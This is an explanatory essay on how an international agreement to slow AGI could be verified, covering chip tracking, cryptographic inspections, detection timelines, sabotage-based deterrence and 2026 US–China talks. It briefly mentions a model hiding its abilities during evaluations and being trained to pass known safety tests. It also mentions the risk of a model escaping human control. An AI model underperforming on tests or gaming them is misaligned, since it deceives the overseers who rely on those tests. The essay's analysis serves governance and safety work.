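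Governments can fear the same outcome and still differ over how much risk to accept. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million before the first atomic test. They worry that officials in an AI race would accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control, which is over 30,000 times as high.

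A crisis could bring the two views closer. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that a terrorist attack using AI, or a near miss, could similarly push rivals to cooperate quickly. But the countries would have to design their inspections in a hurry.

A promise not to build dangerous AI is too vague to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers only agreements whose violation would leave evidence that another country could in principle observe. Negotiators therefore need a measurable substitute for danger, such as the number of computing operations used to train a model or its score on a test of hacking ability.

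Either substitute could fail even if inspectors measured it perfectly. Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, then after three years a fixed cap would allow models that would have needed eight times the cap when the countries signed. A limit based on test scores could fail because a model might hide its abilities during the test.

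The two countries would also have to decide whether the limit would be the same for both. A common limit at the level of the best American models would let China catch up. If each country froze its AI at its present level, China would stay about seven months behind for as long as the agreement lasted. That would strengthen Chinese suspicions that American proposals for a slowdown are meant to contain China.

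### What inspectors can check

Harack and colleagues rated how well countries could verify several kinds of agreement, both in 2025 and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate some misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
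| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

An agreement to slow the development of AGI would mostly regulate data centres, so countries could not have verified it in 2025 but might be able to within a few years. This assessment already allows for some unfavourable conditions. For example, Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train a large model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

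Their approach relies on chips because chips are physical objects. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them. Satellites can find large data centres and their power supplies, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Baker and colleagues say inspectors would have to confirm that a country used its chips as it declared, and that it did not use any others in secret. To check for secret use, inspectors can compare the computation reported for a data centre with the most its chips could have done. If they can account for 95 per cent of the capacity of a data centre with 100,000 chips, the missing 5 per cent is equivalent to 5,000 chips. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips running for several months,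 so that gap could hide a large-scale project. In a data centre with a million chips, inspectors would have to account for 99.5 per cent to keep the gap to 5,000 chips.

Inspectors would also have to look for secret data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think satellites would find these easily. That may be true of one enormous building, but satellites would be much less useful if a country spread its chips over many ordinary-looking sites. In that case, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory onward. This is easier while most of the world's advanced chips pass through the same few firms, including Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch toolmaker ASML. It will become harder as China makes more of its own chips.

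Algorithms are the hardest part of AI development to monitor. A team can discover a better training method without building anything or using noticeably more electricity. Small projects are hard to find too. In 2025 it cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train one of the largest models, but only thousands to modify a published one. An agreement could therefore limit new frontier models much more effectively than it could limit what people do with models they already have.

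Limits on military AI would also be hard to verify, because armies and companies often use the same AI. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspectors could not tell the two uses apart without seeing military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would give military AI recognisable features, such as watermarks or separate hardware. This might help with arms control, but it would not reduce the danger of a civilian model escaping human control.

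Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Countries could use the last three with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The first three still need a lot of research, and a cheater could probably get around them today. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build external monitoring devices in as little as several months. New features inside the chips would take years, because companies would have to redesign the chips and replace many of those already in use.

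Hendrycks and his co-authors dismiss a voluntary moratorium partly because countries have no way to verify it. The two verification reports suggest that engineers could solve this problem, given money and time. Brundage co-wrote both, so they are not independent support for his case. Even with better verification, some uncertainty would remain. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, conceded the same about a treaty on nuclear missiles in 1988, but argued that its inspections were good enough.

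### Checking without giving away secrets

An inspector who could read a model's code and weights could help a rival copy it. A list of all chip locations would help a saboteur. Countries may therefore reject inspections even when they intend to comply with the agreement. This problem would get worse if governments took over AI development, because commercial models and military secrets might end up in the same buildings.

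Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, explains how computers could do most of the inspecting:

1. As a data centre works, its hardware produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that identify data without revealing them.
2. The inspected country later sends the original data to a neutral data centre that both countries guard.
3. A computer there checks the data against the commitments, so the country cannot substitute something harmless.
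4. The computer runs the agreed tests and releases only the results.

The inspectors can keep their tests secret too. A test of whether a model knows how to make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge. A developer that knew the questions in advance could also train the model to pass the test without making it safer.

Part of what an agreement would need already works. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have run agreed code on one another's private data without revealing the data. They used confidential computing, which is available on some leading AI chips. But its designers built it for commercial customers, and Harack doubts that it would survive a determined attack by the United States or China.

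Each country would also have to trust the monitoring equipment. Nobody can examine the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so China could not be sure that an American chip had no hidden functions. It may be best to monitor with separate, simpler devices, which the two countries could manufacture together using older technology.

### Catching a cheat in time

Inspections need to be fast as well as reliable. A country that keeps to the agreement must have enough time to detect a secret project, confirm the violation and respond before the project succeeds.

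Suppose the United States and China agree to freeze their AI at its present level. The United States could build a forbidden system in nine months if it broke the agreement. China, which is seven months behind, would need 16. Inspectors would take four months to notice a secret project, and governments would take two more to confirm the evidence. The country that kept the agreement would then restart its own programme.

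| Who cheats | Cheater finishes | Honest country restarts | Honest country finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Month 16 | Month 6 | Month 15 |
| United States | Month 9 | Month 6 | Month 22 |

If China cheats, the United States still finishes first, but with only a month left for safety. The United States can take at most seven months, the length of its lead, to detect and confirm the cheating. If the United States cheats, China cannot win by restarting. It has three months, from month 6 to month 9, to stop the American project in some other way.

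The threat to resume the race may therefore protect the leader against cheating, but it cannot protect the follower. Under a common ceiling that let China catch up, it would protect neither country. Both would be nine months from a forbidden system, and the country that cheated first would finish six months ahead.

Secret projects will probably be slower than open ones because they have fewer chips. If secrecy halved the cheater's speed, a cheating China would need 32 months to finish and a cheating United States 18. An honest United States would finish 17 months before China, and an honest China would have 12 months to stop the United States. Inspections that keep secret projects small are useful even if they miss some.

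Faster AI progress has the opposite effect. If automation made research three times as fast, the United States would need three months to build the forbidden system and China just over five. Neither country could confirm the other's cheating before month 6, after the system had been built. To prevent this, an agreement would have to set its limit much further from the dangerous systems or have inspectors monitor data centres continuously.

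Inspectors may also miss a secret project by chance. If they have a 25 per cent chance of noticing it each month, they will find it within four months 68 per cent of the time and within seven months 87 per cent of the time.

Brundage wants countries to decide in advance how they would respond to each kind of violation. They could refuse to sell chips to the cheater, impose tariffs or embargoes, and in extreme cases threaten military action. Most of these measures are slow. An embargo on new chips, for example, does not affect the ones a cheater already has. Turning off the cheater's chips remotely would work faster, but a country would be reluctant to install chips that its rival could turn off. If China had only three months to stop an American project, it might consider sabotage.

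### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the threat of sabotage could restrain states even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It has four steps:

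1. A rival on the verge of superintelligence threatens a state's survival, whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it.
2. The threatened state can sabotage the project. It might start by secretly corrupting the training, then attack the data centre's cooling or power with malware, and finally use missiles.
3. The rival cannot reliably protect itself. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and hackers or disloyal staff could still damage it.
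4. Each state expects an attack if it tries to dominate the others, so none of them tries.

Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that states are already in roughly this position. To make it more stable, they propose that states explain how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The last idea comes from the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. The plan also includes using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so it could eventually lead to an agreement.

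Sabotage could be much faster than an embargo, but a state has to know when to use it. Spies may find a data centre without learning how close its researchers are to a breakthrough. Brundage points out that the balance between AI companies already shifts within weeks or months. A state planning sabotage therefore has as little time as a treaty inspector to detect a rival's progress, and it gets less cooperation from the rival.

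It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A missile launch is obvious, but AI improves gradually, and the same chips can run a chatbot or train its successor. According to Hendrycks and his co-authors, a state can expect sabotage if any rival thinks its project is too risky. Peace would then depend on the judgment of the most nervous government. Inspections could help governments distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones, but only if the governments had agreed on what counted as dangerous.

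Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly object that sabotage could lead to war. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, rival states could deter them only with missiles. Better security, which helps the leader prevent theft, would therefore make this kind of deterrence more dangerous.

Secret sabotage carries less risk of war, but it may not deter anyone. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider it an advantage that some attacks would look like the technical faults common in training, but a developer that mistook an attack for a fault would fix it and carry on. Karl Mueller notes in the RAND collection that a victim who cannot identify the attacker cannot credibly threaten to retaliate, so states might sabotage each other more often than MAIM's proponents intend.

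The first step is also open to doubt. If James Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect a country that came second, that country has much less reason to attack. Mueller adds that leaders might attack anyway if they wrongly believed their rival was about to become invincible. Sabotage could delay a dangerous project by some months, but it seems a poor substitute for an agreement that both sides can verify.

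### Whether a faster race would be safer

Treaties and deterrence both work less well when countries do not know how advanced their rivals are. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, concludes in her essay that it may be safer to reach AGI quickly. She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states have to guess at one another's abilities and intentions. The United States and the Soviet Union went through a similar period from 1945 to 1962, with crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter period would leave less time for mistakes. AGI might then help governments avoid war by predicting, for example, how a rival would react to a blockade.

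Brundage takes the opposite view in the same collection, because he thinks developers are already skipping precautions to stay ahead. In 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all had safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers were getting days or weeks to examine a new model, when they had sometimes had months before. He also warns of a "flash war", in which automated weapons react to one another so fast that a conflict escalates before people can stop it.

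The two also disagree about timing. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so a faster race could remove many years of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, a faster race could shorten the wait only slightly.

Kreps's argument also depends on openness. She assumes that governments can see the size of their rivals' training runs and the performance of their models, but she admits that a state revealing this may lose to one that does not. A race gives states more reason to hide their progress. Slow development with good inspections would also reduce uncertainty and leave more time to respond to cheating. Her argument is stronger against a slowdown without inspections, which could leave each country unsure for years what the other was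 doing in secret.

### What governments agreed in 2026

At their summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical written statements from the two governments, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the next talks were due by November.

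The channel will need rules for reporting incidents as well as a telephone line. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. An obvious candidate is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Such reports could help both governments see the danger in the same way, but they would not limit what either country builds.

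Trump ruled out a limit at the time, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, which is longer than most estimates.

The two presidents agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to keep humans involved in military decisions, but the agreement is unwritten and vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not said which military actions count as major, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance. Harack and colleagues consider verification hardest for military AI.

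China's state news agency gave a broader account of the talks, reporting that Xi had urged both countries to work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump told Fox News that they both wanted "moderate regulations" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). But Bessent insisted that the United States must stay ahead, and three days before the meeting his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Chinese officials who suspected that American talk of safety was really about containing China had little reason to change their minds.

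On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

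| Step | Shared view of the danger | Stated limit | Way to check | Response to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China talks and incident channel | Partly | No | No | No |
| Shenzhen understanding | Partly | Vague and unwritten | No | No |
| Paris Call | Yes, among those who signed | No | Partly, through outside testing | No |

On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The appeal meets none of the four conditions, though independent oversight could eventually provide a way to check compliance.

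Countries can prepare for inspections before they agree on a limit. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments start tracking AI chips, fund research on monitoring devices and keep AI data centres away from military equipment. If governments wait for the framework to begin this work, they could sign it in November 2027 and still need several years before they could check compliance.
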